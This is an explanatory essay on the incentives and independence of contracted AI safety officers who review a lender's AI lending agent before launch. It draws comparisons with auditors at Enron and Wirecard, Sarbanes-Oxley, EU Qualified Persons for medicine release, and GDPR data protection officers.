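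But boards can punish bad pay advice because they can see it. Companies publish what they pay their chief executives, so a board can compare its own chief executive's pay with others' a year later. Chacon and colleagues found that directors got more shareholder votes after replacing the consultant of an overpaid chief executive. The lender doesn't publish how often its agent wrongly declines seasonal workers, and shareholders don't vote on it, so directors may never hear about the mistake and would then have no reason to drop the officer who missed it.

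Pay consultants can also please a client without writing anything false. They help choose which companies the board compares its chief executive's pay with, and if those companies pay generously, almost any salary looks reasonable. In the same way, the safety officer could compare the agent with the lender's strictest loan officers, which would shrink the gap for seasonal workers.

### What refusing would cost her

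Suppose one safety officer is an employee who earns $300,000 a year, and another is a contractor with five clients who each pay her $60,000 a year. Both want to stop a launch. Each has a 30% chance of being dismissed if she refuses to approve it, and would need a year to replace the lost income. These numbers are invented.

The employee's expected loss from refusing is 30% of $300,000, or $90,000. The contractor's is 30% of $60,000, or $18,000. Even if the client dropped her, she would lose $60,000 and still have four clients.

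Now suppose the client also promises the contractor $40,000 when the agent goes live. If her refusal stops the launch, she loses that money for certain. Or suppose the client plans to hire her to build its next two agents after a successful launch, which would earn her a profit of $100,000, and would drop that plan if she refused.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from refusing | Share of $300,000 basic income |
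|---|---|---|
| Employee, salary only | $90,000 | 30% |
| Contractor, fixed fee only | $18,000 | 6% |
| Contractor with launch bonus | $58,000 | 19% |
| Contractor with follow-on building work | $118,000 | 39% |
| Contractor with both | $158,000 | 53% |

The fixed fee makes the contractor much freer than the employee, but the building work more than reverses this. The building work would be a problem even if she had no fear of dismissal, since she'd lose $100,000 just by being right about the launch.

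The 30% figure understates the contractor's risk. Her client can usually end the contract without giving a reason, whereas firing a senior employee is slower and more embarrassing. She might also lose other work if she became known for blocking launches. If refusing gave her an 80% chance of losing both this client and a second one that heard about it, her expected loss in fixed fees would be $96,000, slightly more than the employee's expected loss.

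She also needs several clients of similar size. Someone working two or three days a week for one company, as Virtova proposes, has room for perhaps one more. If two clients paid her $150,000 each, a 30% chance of dismissal by one would mean an expected loss of $45,000. A contractor who has just left a full-time job and has only one client would be as exposed as an employee and have less protection.

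Employees' pay often depends on launches too. HatchWorks AI's *Fractional Chief AI Officer*, a provider's guide for buyers, estimates that a full-time chief AI officer receives a yearly bonus of $40,000 to $100,000 and stock worth $50,000 to $150,000 or more. If $40,000 of the employee's bonus in the example depended on the launch, her expected loss from refusing would rise to $130,000. A contractor with a fixed fee and no shares could be more independent than the employee.

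Many contracted officers work for a consultancy. If a client leaves because an officer objected to a deployment, the consultancy loses the business, but the officer keeps her salary, at least for a while. However, her manager may care more than she does about keeping the client, and could replace her with a more agreeable colleague.

### How contracted AI officers are paid

Providers mostly advertise fixed monthly fees, which is reassuring. HatchWorks AI charges $5,000 to $30,000 a month for one to three days a week, although a comparison table in the same guide stops at $15,000. Kuware's *Fractional Chief AI Officer* offers two days a week, a monthly advisory arrangement with weekly oversight, or a 90-day "sprint", and lists no prices. Neither firm mentions a success fee, nor do Kriv AI or TrustAI, whose monthly fees are broadly similar. The contracts are private, so they could still include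 bonuses.

However, a provider can tie an officer's interests to the launch without calling anything a success fee. HatchWorks AI tells buyers to hold the officer accountable for business results such as lower costs, higher revenue and "time-to-production for AI initiatives". An officer who delays the lending agent by three weeks adds three weeks to its time-to-production. If her client considers that measure when deciding whether to renew her contract, part of her future income depends on launching quickly.

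HatchWorks AI also sells the engineering, and advertises this ("we don't just advise—we execute"). In the first month of an engagement, the officer ranks the client's possible uses of AI. In the second, she drafts the approval process and designs the first pilots. In the third, she writes a plan for the next six to twelve months, which HatchWorks AI's own engineers could then carry out. The same firm could end up recommending a project, writing the rules for approving it, building it and advising on whether it is ready.

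Buying AI advice and engineering together is probably sensible for a company that mainly wants working AI, but it's a poor way to get someone who can refuse a deployment. HatchWorks AI says the usual failure in AI consulting is a firm that presents a strategy and disappears, and a client whose pilots never reach customers may well be better off with someone who can finish them. People who build a system also tend to know its weak points.

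Kuware also sells AI consulting, and promises to tell clients honestly whether they need a project or an ongoing officer. It may do so, but the choice affects Kuware's income, and a small company without AI expertise has little way to check the advice.

The length of the first contract creates a less obvious pressure to approve. HatchWorks AI's initial engagements typically run for 90 days, so the client may be deciding whether to extend the contract around the time the officer reviews its first system. Even if her monthly fee is the same for either verdict, she could expect a longer contract if she says yes.

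### Fee arrangements that make refusal cheaper

The lender can start by paying a fixed fee for a fixed term, with no launch bonus and no target for how quickly projects go live. A twelve-month term would leave some time between any one verdict and the decision to renew. The lender could also schedule that decision for a month when no launch is pending.

The lender could also pay for large reviews in advance. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, made a similar agreement with New York's attorney general in 2008 that required upfront payment for ratings, according to Duflo and colleagues. If the lender pays the officer before she sees the agent's test results, it can't withhold that fee because it dislikes her answer, though it can still give the next review to someone else.

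Paid notice would reduce the contractor's loss if the lender dismissed her. In the invented example, dismissal costs her $60,000. Six months' paid notice would cut that to $30,000, and her expected loss from refusing would fall from $18,000 to $9,000. With the 90 days' notice that Kriv AI's contracts provide after the first year, her expected loss would be about $13,500. The lender would pay for this protection only if it ended the contract early, so it's cheap for a client that doesn't expect to do that.

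Notice pay does little against larger temptations, since $9,000 saved is small next to $100,000 of building work. It also doesn't keep the agent offline. The lender could launch the agent the next day and pay the officer to stay at home for six months, unless the contract also keeps her objection in force until the board has dealt with it.

The lender should therefore bar the officer and her firm from building its AI systems or taking commissions from its vendors, during the contract and for perhaps a year afterwards. US law limits what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Congress tightened those limits after Enron collapsed, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting. A bar would do more for the contractor in the example than any amount of notice pay, because it would reduce her expected loss to that of someone on a fixed fee.

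A bar would require the lender to find two firms and get them to cooperate, and the evidence that it improves the advice is mixed. There was a similar fear that pay consultants who also sold other services would recommend high pay to protect that business. But Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist, in *The Incentives of Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, looked at 755 large US companies in 2006 and found no widespread evidence of higher pay where consultants had more to gain from such sales. Chacon and colleagues note that Murphy and Sandino did find that consultants who sold other services recommended higher pay.

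In 2009, the US began requiring companies to disclose what they paid their pay consultants for other services, and many switched to specialists who sold nothing else. Chu and colleagues found that the companies that switched paid their chief executives 9.7% more than similar companies that stayed with consultants who sold several services. If selling other services had been the main problem, their pay levels should have fallen. Some of these companies may have switched to find a more agreeable adviser. A chief executive who wants a compliant safety officer can likewise find one who has never built anything, so a bar on those who have works better if the board chooses the officer.

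The lender could also copy Gujarat's re-checks without changing who pays. Its board could hire a second expert to re-examine one in five of the officer's approvals, chosen at random after she has signed. The expert would rerun the tests on the approved version and look at the raw results. If the officer knew this might happen, explaining away an awkward result would be riskier for her.

Paying her for accuracy, as the Gujarat researchers did in the second year, would be harder. The re-checks would catch launches she shouldn't have approved, but no similar test would cover launches she stopped. A bonus for never approving a bad system would encourage her to approve as little as possible, and the lender would soon stop listening to her. It would be safer to use the re-checks when deciding whether to renew her contract.

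The most ambitious remedy is to have someone other than the company choose and pay the officer. A bank that finances several small lenders could collect a fixed contribution from each, pool the money and assign an officer to every lender. No lender could then reward a favorable verdict or hire a softer officer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their scheme in Gujarat had an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. Research money funded that pool, and in every existing market they knew of, the company under audit hired its own auditor, so companies evidently don't set up such pools by themselves.

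Frequent random reassignment would suit AI officers less well than pollution auditors, because a new officer might need months to learn how the lender's systems work and which engineers to ask. The Gujarat researchers suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a term of two or three years would probably make sense for AI officers. An officer could become attached to the client over that time, which is a reason to keep the re-checks.

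An insurer could pay the officer instead. If it covered the lender against claims over bad AI decisions, it would lose money when she missed a serious flaw, so it would have a reason to want an accurate review. It could also refuse to cover the agent without her approval, which would give her more power than most contracts do. But the insurer's incentive extends only to losses it has to cover. If the seasonal workers never learn why the agent declined them, they won't sue, and the insurer may be as willing as the head of lending to let the launch go ahead.

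## Why did paid outside gatekeepers fail at Enron and Wirecard?

Like a contracted safety officer, an auditor is paid by the company it checks. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company went bankrupt in December 2001. EY approved those of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. Both auditors were among the largest audit firms, which have the most to lose from a scandal, so these cases suggest that concern for reputation doesn't reliably keep outside professionals honest.

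A gatekeeper can fail by not knowing about a problem, by knowing and not objecting, or by objecting and then losing the argument or the job. Enron and Wirecard provide examples of all three failures, which need different remedies.

### Andersen knew and kept the client

Enron used private partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. In *Report of Investigation*, a committee of Enron's board (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) concluded that the directors and managers had failed to oversee these deals. The committee found that such deals had raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

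Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) puts its fees for work related to the partnerships at $5.7 million, so Andersen was auditing deals it had helped with. The committee of Enron directors concluded that Andersen hadn't met its professional responsibilities or told the board about its concerns. C.E. Andrews, a senior Andersen partner, called the committee's report a "self-review" meant to shift blame away from Enron's leaders. That's a fair criticism, but Andrews had already told a Senate committee that Andersen's judgement about one partnership "turned out to be wrong", as Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001) reports.

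Andersen's partners had doubts about Enron's accounting well before the collapse. In February 1999, Andersen gave a presentation to the audit committee of Enron's board. On a related internal document, David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account, wrote by hand that Andersen was on board with Enron's accounting practices, but that many of them pushed limits. Both documents are exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Hearing 107-511* (2002).

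Two years later, in February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its aggressive deals and whether the fees might make Andersen look less independent. According to an email recording the meeting, those fees could one day reach $100 million a year. The partners decided Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk, and kept the client.

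This was a terrible decision according to the reputation theory. Enron brought in only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, and the scandal helped destroy the firm. But the partners who dealt with Enron had different incentives from the firm as a whole. Duncan's career depended heavily on Enron, and he shared the damage to Andersen's reputation with partners all over the world.

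### Carl Bass objected and lost his role

Carl Bass was a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's other auditors on difficult accounting questions. From 1999 he objected in emails to several of Enron's practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. He was uncomfortable with Enron using its own shares to back certain financial contracts and described risks that later materialized. In 2000 he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster, according to Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*.

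Bass had the expertise and had seen enough of the deals to object, but the team that audited Enron could ignore his advice. Federal prosecutors later alleged that the team had gone directly against accounting methods approved by his group. Enron executives complained about him to Duncan, and an Andersen executive wrote that the "client sees need to replace Carl". In 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

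Enron only had to get one person at its audit firm replaced. It didn't have to fire the firm or publicly threaten to, and the firm would still sign its accounts afterwards. Similarly, a client of an AI consultancy could ask for a different officer and still advertise that the same respected firm oversees its AI.

The objection didn't protect Bass afterwards, either. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) names him among seven Andersen accountants the board wanted to discipline. The board later revoked his licence and another partner's for violating professional standards in their audits. AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reports that the dispute was still going on nearly a decade after the collapse. CBS News reported that one former accounting professor said Bass deserved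 a medal instead.

### EY didn't ask the bank

Wirecard claimed that much of its business ran through three partner companies, which processed card payments for merchants Wirecard had found. In 2014 this business supplied half of Wirecard's reported revenue and three-quarters of its operating profit before depreciation, according to Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), an investigation of EY's files for the German parliament. The partners supposedly paid most of what they owed into trust accounts managed by a trustee in Singapore.

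Storbeck, a Financial Times journalist, reports that for at least three years EY failed to request account information directly from the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold large sums. EY relied on letters from the trustee instead of making this obvious check.

The 2018 letter should have worried EY. Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021) found that the letter lacked the account numbers included in earlier letters, and that EY's files didn't show whether the trustee had sent it directly to the auditors. EY's background checks also listed the trustee as company secretary of a firm connected to one of the three partners. The investigators found no sign that EY had looked into this possible conflict of interest.

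KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows how little independent evidence there was for the partners' payments. Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the company's managers, had hired KPMG in October 2019 after the Financial Times published allegations of fraud. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace only €85 million of the payments, about 8% of the total, to bank statements. The other €1 billion or so had supposedly gone into the trust accounts, but KPMG received only the trustee's letters as evidence.

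EY's ignorance of the Wirecard fraud was avoidable. When it planned the 2016 audit, it told its staff that evidence from outsiders counts for more than statements by management. Bank documents can be forged too, though, and EY has described the case as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it.

### EY objected, then gave way within a week

EY also nearly refused Wirecard a clean opinion three years before the collapse. In 2016 a partner at EY's Indian firm passed on allegations about Hermes, an Indian business that Wirecard had bought. Senior Wirecard managers allegedly owned part of the fund that had sold it, and staff were allegedly inventing revenue so the fund would receive a further payment of up to €110 million. The partner also said Hermes's finance chief had asked him what "personal compensation" he would want for accepting the revenue figures.

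EY took the allegations seriously at first and told the supervisory board. Wirecard's finance chief offered to disclose his personal finances, then withdrew the offer four days later. Wirecard's executives also hired EY's forensic team, which investigates fraud, to look into the allegations, so the team was working for people who might have been involved. The executives then took months to provide the data.

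The dispute came to a head in spring 2017, shortly before Wirecard was due to publish its results. Rödl & Partner reconstructed the sequence from EY's files:

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 March | EY told the finance chief that some revenue lacked adequate proof and that it might qualify its opinion |
| 29 March | EY told the supervisory board in writing that it would qualify its opinion unless it got answers to more than 20 questions |
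| 3 April | EY told the chief executive, Markus Braun, that Wirecard was not where it should be |
| 4 April | The forensic team reported signs of inflated profit, and said it had not yet done interviews or an email review for the other three allegations |
| 5 April | EY gave the group accounts a clean opinion |

A qualified opinion is a public statement that the auditor can't fully vouch for the accounts, so EY was threatening something serious. But over the next week it received mostly spoken and written assurances from Wirecard's executives. The people who signed a declaration denying a stake in the fund included an executive whom the whistleblower had accused of directing the fake revenue. Notes from the meeting on 5 April record that the chairman of the supervisory board was pleased about the clean opinion.

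Rödl & Partner had about a month, worked only from EY's written files, and treated anything undocumented as not done. The firm expressly gave no verdict on the audits as a whole. EY may have had unrecorded reasons for dropping 20 questions about possible fraud in a week, but it's hard to think of one that would justify it. The forensic team finished a year later without doing all the planned interviews. It said its findings could support the allegations but neither confirmed nor refuted them.

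EY seems to have lacked courage more than authority or information. It could have published a qualified opinion without anyone's permission. The deadline probably made that harder, because a delay or a bad opinion would have alarmed investors immediately, while the harm from trusting the executives might never come. A safety officer could feel the same pressure the day before a launch. Her contract could require her to record the new evidence that persuaded her whenever she withdraws an objection. Under such a rule, EY would have had to record that its main new evidence was assurances from the accused executives.

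### What finally stopped Wirecard

KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not determine whether the revenue from the partners existed. The next morning, Wirecard announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. A company can easily present a missing answer as good news. If the lender's officer writes that she "found no evidence of unfairness" because nobody gave her the data, she should expect the lender to quote the finding in its launch announcement and omit the reason.

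But KPMG had been right to question the balances. By then a new trustee supposedly held the money at two other banks, in the Philippines. KPMG had copies of letters from both banks, apparently confirming the balances, but wouldn't rely on them until the banks' own offices for such inquiries confirmed them directly. EY, which was auditing the 2019 accounts, pursued the same point, and the banks said the documents were false.

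On 18 June 2020, Wirecard announced that EY couldn't get enough evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet (NoCash, *Wirecard AG postpones 2019 annual financial statements*, 2020). Lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if Wirecard didn't produce audited accounts by the next day. The company filed for insolvency a week later.

Wirecard's auditor, EY, eventually stopped the company by withholding a signature that its lenders required. EY had the same power in 2017, when the lenders also required its signature. By the time it refused to sign, however, journalists had made the allegations public, the supervisory board had brought in a second firm, and EY had contacted the banks.

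The penalties came late and varied a lot. Andersen lost clients quickly, and in 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. It stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new clients "of public interest" for two years, but The Independent reports that EY could keep its existing clients and appeal. A gatekeeper who expects a penalty like EY's has much less to fear than the reputation theory suggests.

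### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 puts a committee of independent directors in charge of a listed company's auditor. It also bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services, including bookkeeping, designing its financial systems and running its internal audits. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must rotate off the account after five years. The act also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects samples of audit firms' work.

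| Failure | What the act changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Inspectors can find audits with weak evidence | They check only a sample, after the auditor has signed |
| Knowing and not objecting | Less consulting income at stake, and new partners look at the accounts | The company still pays the audit firm |
| Objecting and being overruled | Executives no longer choose the auditor | The firm can still overrule or reassign its own specialist |

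Audits seem to have improved. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) compared US companies that went bankrupt before and after the scandals, and found that auditors had become more likely to warn beforehand that a company might not survive. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. These firms tended to do worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients moved to stricter auditors.

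It's harder to show that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused the improvement, because it applied to almost every listed company at once and auditors had just watched Andersen collapse. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed the research in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved but that the evidence on causes was weak. The best comparison may be Lamoreaux's (2016) study of foreign companies listed in the United States, since only some countries let American inspectors in. Auditors who faced possible inspection warned more often that companies might not survive and reported more weaknesses in the companies' controls. This fits the Gujarat experiment, where re-checks probably accounted for part of the gain in honesty.

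The Wirecard case gives reason to doubt that board control of the auditor is enough by itself. German law already required the supervisory board to commission the audit, and in March 2017 EY took its concerns directly to that board in writing. Rödl & Partner's account gives no sign that the directors told EY to insist on better evidence.

### Are scandals a fair sample?

A defender of auditors could reasonably object that studying only disasters would make almost any safeguard look useless. Andersen audited more than 2,000 public companies, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that had no scandal. When an auditor refuses to accept a false figure, the client usually corrects it before publishing, so newspapers have no scandal to report.

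There is decent evidence that quiet refusals are common. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe cases in which they thought a client was trying to manipulate its earnings. The auditors described 515 cases, and in many of them they had made the client change the accounts. Their recollections probably flatter them, but they also admitted letting many attempts through. They were more likely to insist on a correction when the amount was large. They were also more likely to insist when the client was small, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes an outsider will stand up to an important client.

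Public refusals are also fairly common. Auditors of US public companies warn many times a year that a client may not survive, even though the warning can scare off lenders and customers. Auditors also resign, and a listed US company must then report the departure and any recent disagreement over its accounts.

But a refusal doesn't always stop the client. Lennox (2000) estimated what audit opinions British companies would have received if those that kept their auditor had switched, and those that switched had stayed. The results suggested that companies kept or replaced auditors to avoid bad opinions, with some success. Raghunandan and Rama (1999) found that US companies whose auditor had resigned were less likely to get one of the largest firms as a replacement than companies that had dismissed theirs. Some clients lose access to the most reputable auditors, but most can still find another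 auditor to sign their accounts.

Enron and Wirecard are therefore very weak evidence of how often paid gatekeepers fail, but better evidence of how they fail and which safeguards can be in place when they do. Andersen had a specialist who understood the deals, and EY had a whistleblower, a forensic team and access to the board. A lender that buys similar safeguards for its AI agent shouldn't assume they will work when a launch is worth a lot of money.

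### What an AI safety officer lacks

Even a weak auditor has some leverage that the lender's officer doesn't. Wirecard could mislead EY, but it couldn't publish audited accounts without EY's opinion. The lender can usually launch its agent without an opinion from its officer, unless an outsider such as its bank has asked for one.

Auditors also have shared standards. Rödl & Partner could compare EY's 2017 work with published German standards on evidence and fraud, and an auditor under pressure can cite the same standards. No widely accepted standard sets out how large a gap between seasonal workers and other applicants is too large, or how many test cases an officer must examine before she approves a lending agent. The auditors in the 2002 survey were less likely to demand a correction when the rules were vague and the client hadn't structured a deal around them. Without a clear standard,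 the officer will probably also find it hard to insist on a delay, because the head of lending can always say that another expert would accept the result. It would help if the two of them agreed in writing on a maximum gap before the tests ran.

The officer also has no professional licence to lose. The Texas board's treatment of Bass shows that licensing can be used to punish someone who objected, but licensing also lets a regulator act against an auditor who signs carelessly. An AI safety officer who approves a bad system may lose a client and some reputation, but can offer the same service to another company the next month.

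Licensing also makes an auditor harder to replace quietly. The successor needs a licence too, and under US auditing standards must ask the previous auditor about any disagreements with management before taking on the client. No rule requires anyone to ask the lender's last safety officer why she left. The lender's board could require that conversation before hiring her successor, but her confidentiality clause would need an exception allowing her to answer.

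## Is there a job in which a contracted outsider holds a real veto?

Yes. A company that makes medicines in the European Union can't sell a batch until a "Qualified Person" has certified it, and the Qualified Person can be a part-time contractor. If she refuses, the batch stays in the warehouse, even if the chief executive thinks she is wrong.

Many European companies must also appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information and can be an outsider too. This officer can only advise, but EU law forbids the company to punish them for doing the job, a protection it doesn't give the Qualified Person.

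### How a batch of medicine gets released

Suppose a small company makes an eczema cream. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires the company to have the services of at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, but the company doesn't have to employ this person. The directive's consolidated text (European Union, 2019) requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of about four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and normally to have two years' experience at a licensed manufacturer.

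The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing guide that covers batch release, divides a release into three steps. The company checks how it made and tested the batch, the Qualified Person certifies it, and the company then moves it into saleable stock.

Annex 16 lists 21 conditions that she must ensure are met before she certifies the cream. For example, someone must have audited the factories involved, the ingredients must match the medicine's marketing licence, and the test results must fall within the finished product's limits. Staff must also have investigated any odd results well enough to justify a release, and worked out whether a recent change to the process matters.

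She can delegate all 21 to trained staff or outside firms. She must personally ensure only that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in an official register. This makes the job feasible for a part-timer, but she depends heavily on the company's quality staff. Annex 16 allows this as long as she has continuing assurance that her reliance on them is "well founded".

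If she is satisfied, she signs a certificate for that batch number. Otherwise, the cream stays in quarantine. Inspectors can ask to see the register for at least five years afterwards. The company should have barriers that keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock, such as a separate storage area or a computer system that blocks their release. Theranos had no such barrier, so its staff could use a procedure first and collect the laboratory director's signature later.

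The rules also limit when she may certify a batch. If something unexpected happened during manufacturing, she can certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and effectiveness. So if the cream contains too little of its active ingredient, she can tell the sales director that she isn't allowed to sign, which is much easier than refusing by choice.

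### Dismissing her doesn't release the batch

The company can still end her contract. But the cream stays in quarantine until another Qualified Person, who needs the same qualifications, certifies it and puts their own name in the register. The EU directive also requires the company to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly. In the United Kingdom, which kept the post after leaving the EU, regulators decide who can be named on a manufacturer's licence, according to the Royal Society of Biology, one of the professional bodies that assess candidates. Enron, by contrast, only had to persuade Andersen to move Carl Bass to other work.

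A company could look for a more lenient Qualified Person, but she would risk losing the right to do the job. The directive requires each country to enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and it lets countries suspend her as soon as they begin disciplinary proceedings.

This could soon matter more for contractors. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the EU published a replacement directive on 3 December 2026 and that most of the new rules will apply from December 2028. A February 2026 compromise text from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, keeps the Qualified Person and applies a suspension to "all manufacturing authorisations concerned". If the final version does the same, a contractor suspended over one client's batch would presumably have to stop certifying for every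 client.

That would change the incentives a good deal. Take the invented contractor from the discussion of fees, whose five clients each pay her $60,000 and whose expected loss from refusing one of them was $18,000. A year's suspension from all five for signing a bad batch could cost her $300,000, so she would be better off refusing whenever she thought the chance of suspension was above 6%. An AI safety officer has no licence that could be suspended, so she faces the same $18,000 expected loss for refusing but risks little by signing.

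### What happens when the signatory is a contractor

The Qualified Person's post has an advantage for part-timers because a batch can't be released until she certifies it, so her absence delays the product. By contrast, an AI safety officer who works two days a month can easily miss a change that engineers make between her visits, and the change goes through without her review.

Delay costs money, though, so companies want her to be quick. In *Maintaining control* (2020), a blog post about certifying batches remotely, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, observed that companies with a part-time or contract Qualified Person still need to supply the market while that person is busy elsewhere or can't travel. Remote certification is sensible if she can see all the records. But someone who only ever sees a client's records on a laptop may become more like the outsourced compliance chiefs who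 rarely visited.

MedPharm's advertisement *Qualified Person (QP)* offers a consultancy role "on an as-needed basis" at a company that develops and makes treatments applied to the skin. It asks the contractor both to provide independent oversight of medicines for clinical trials and to "ensure timely release to meet clinical supply timelines". Asking for both is proper, since patients in a trial need their medicine on time. But a contractor who has promised to meet the timeline will probably find it harder to hold a batch back, and a company that pays for the work only as needed can easily call someone else next time.

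Medicine wholesalers must fill a different post, the "Responsible Person", who oversees storage and distribution but doesn't certify batches. *The Responsible Person named on the WDA* (MHRA, 2018) describes outside contractors in this post as a significant feature of the industry, at large companies as well as at small and medium-sized ones that find them cost-effective. MHRA inspectors had begun citing many deficiencies against the Responsible Person, to show the company where its weak link was. In a few cases, the MHRA had removed the person by changing the company's licence against the company's wishes.

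The MHRA therefore doesn't object to contractors, but it wants the arrangement in writing. *Regulatory Expectations for Contract RPs*, a summary of its advice, states that the contract should cover the scope of the role, each side's duties and the contractor's availability, and that the company should review both the contract and the contractor's performance. If a client wants her to spend less time on the job, a contractor can point out that the MHRA can remove contractors who do it badly.

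### How the veto can fail

Nobody seems to have counted how often Qualified Persons refuse a batch, or how often they sign one after the company pressures them. As with auditors, successful refusals go unseen, because the company reworks or destroys the batch and patients never hear of it.

The profession expects some pressure. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2018* (2018), which covers contractors as well as employees, promises guidance on how Qualified Persons can protect themselves and where they can get support "in difficult situations". The society's *QP Code of Practice 2025* (2025) tells them to make senior management aware of the code, including the chief executive or head of the site where practical. An officer who does this in her first week may find it easier to refuse later, because the chief executive will already know that she has obligations to others.

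Pressure on a Qualified Person is most likely to work where the rules leave room for judgement. It is easier to dispute whether the effect of a manufacturing error is "negligible" than whether a test result is outside its limit. The owner of a small company can also act as its Qualified Person if he has the qualifications, in which case the veto is not independent of the owner.

A Qualified Person can also do everything properly and still release a dangerous product. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, because a Chinese supplier's active ingredient contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The likely cause was a change to the supplier's manufacturing process in 2012. Qualified Persons presumably certified many batches in the years between. The routine tests didn't cover NDMA and the results were within the limits, so the Qualified Persons weren't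 necessarily careless.

This case shows that the Qualified Person's veto is narrow. A Qualified Person decides whether a batch matches what regulators have already approved, and other people have decided whether the medicine is safe enough to sell. The lender's officer must decide both how large a gap between seasonal workers and other applicants is acceptable and whether this version of the agent exceeds that limit. The first decision is more open to argument, and she makes it without a regulator's backing.

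### The data protection officer has protection but no veto

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people, or using sensitive data about them, on a large scale. Article 37 allows the officer to be an employee or to work under a service contract. Many are outside contractors, and at least one firm that supplies them, the DPO Centre, now offers outsourced AI officers too.

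Article 38 would solve many of the problems the risk chiefs at MF Global faced. The company must involve the officer properly and in good time in everything that concerns personal data. It must provide enough resources and may not tell the officer how to carry out their tasks. It can't dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

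But Article 39 lists those tasks as informing, advising, monitoring and cooperating with the regulator. If the lender wanted to feed applicants' bank records into its agent, it would probably have to assess the risks first and ask the data protection officer for advice. It could then reject the advice and go ahead, though under guidance from EU regulators it should record its reasons. According to the same guidance, the company, not the officer, is answerable for breaking the law, so the officer also has less at stake than a Qualified Person.

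The officer can still contact the regulator, which can ban a company from using the data. Italy's regulator imposed such a ban on ChatGPT in 2023, though there is no sign that a data protection officer prompted it. The possibility that an officer will contact the regulator probably makes some managers more careful.

In 2023, data protection authorities investigated whether these officers could do their work. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024 as *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action*. IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* reports that the authorities contacted 61,962 organizations and officers, and that 15,108 organizations and 2,382 officers replied (28%).

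According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024), the Board found the results encouraging because most officers said they had the necessary skills, clear tasks and the ability to act independently. It also warned about conflicts of interest and insufficient resources and expertise. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB* adds that several authorities thought some external officers had taken on too many clients to give each one enough time. SEC examiners had found the same problem among outsourced compliance chiefs eight years earlier.

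The encouraging findings deserve some caution because the people asking the questions could fine the organizations that answered, and organizations that neglected their officer were probably less likely to reply. An officer who feels free to give any advice can also truthfully report that she is independent, even if management ignores all of it.

### What the X-FAB case adds

The protection from dismissal has limits too. X-FAB, a chipmaker in Dresden, removed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company argued that the two roles conflicted. He sued, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR allowed.

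The CJEU held in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding why and how the company processes personal data. National courts must judge this case by case. JD Supra's *CJEU rules on dismissal of DPOs* explains that the Court also let countries protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does. German law, for example, requires a good reason for any dismissal. Germany's Federal Labour Court still sided with X-FAB in June 2023, more than five years after the company first removed the officer, and decided that his two roles were incompatible.

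Regulators have also enforced the rule against conflicts of interest. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a retail group's subsidiary. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, so he was supervising decisions he had made himself.

A contracted AI safety officer would fail the X-FAB test if she also decided what the client's AI was for or how it should work. Some providers sell that work together with the safety role. The lender could write the Court's test into its contract in one sentence.

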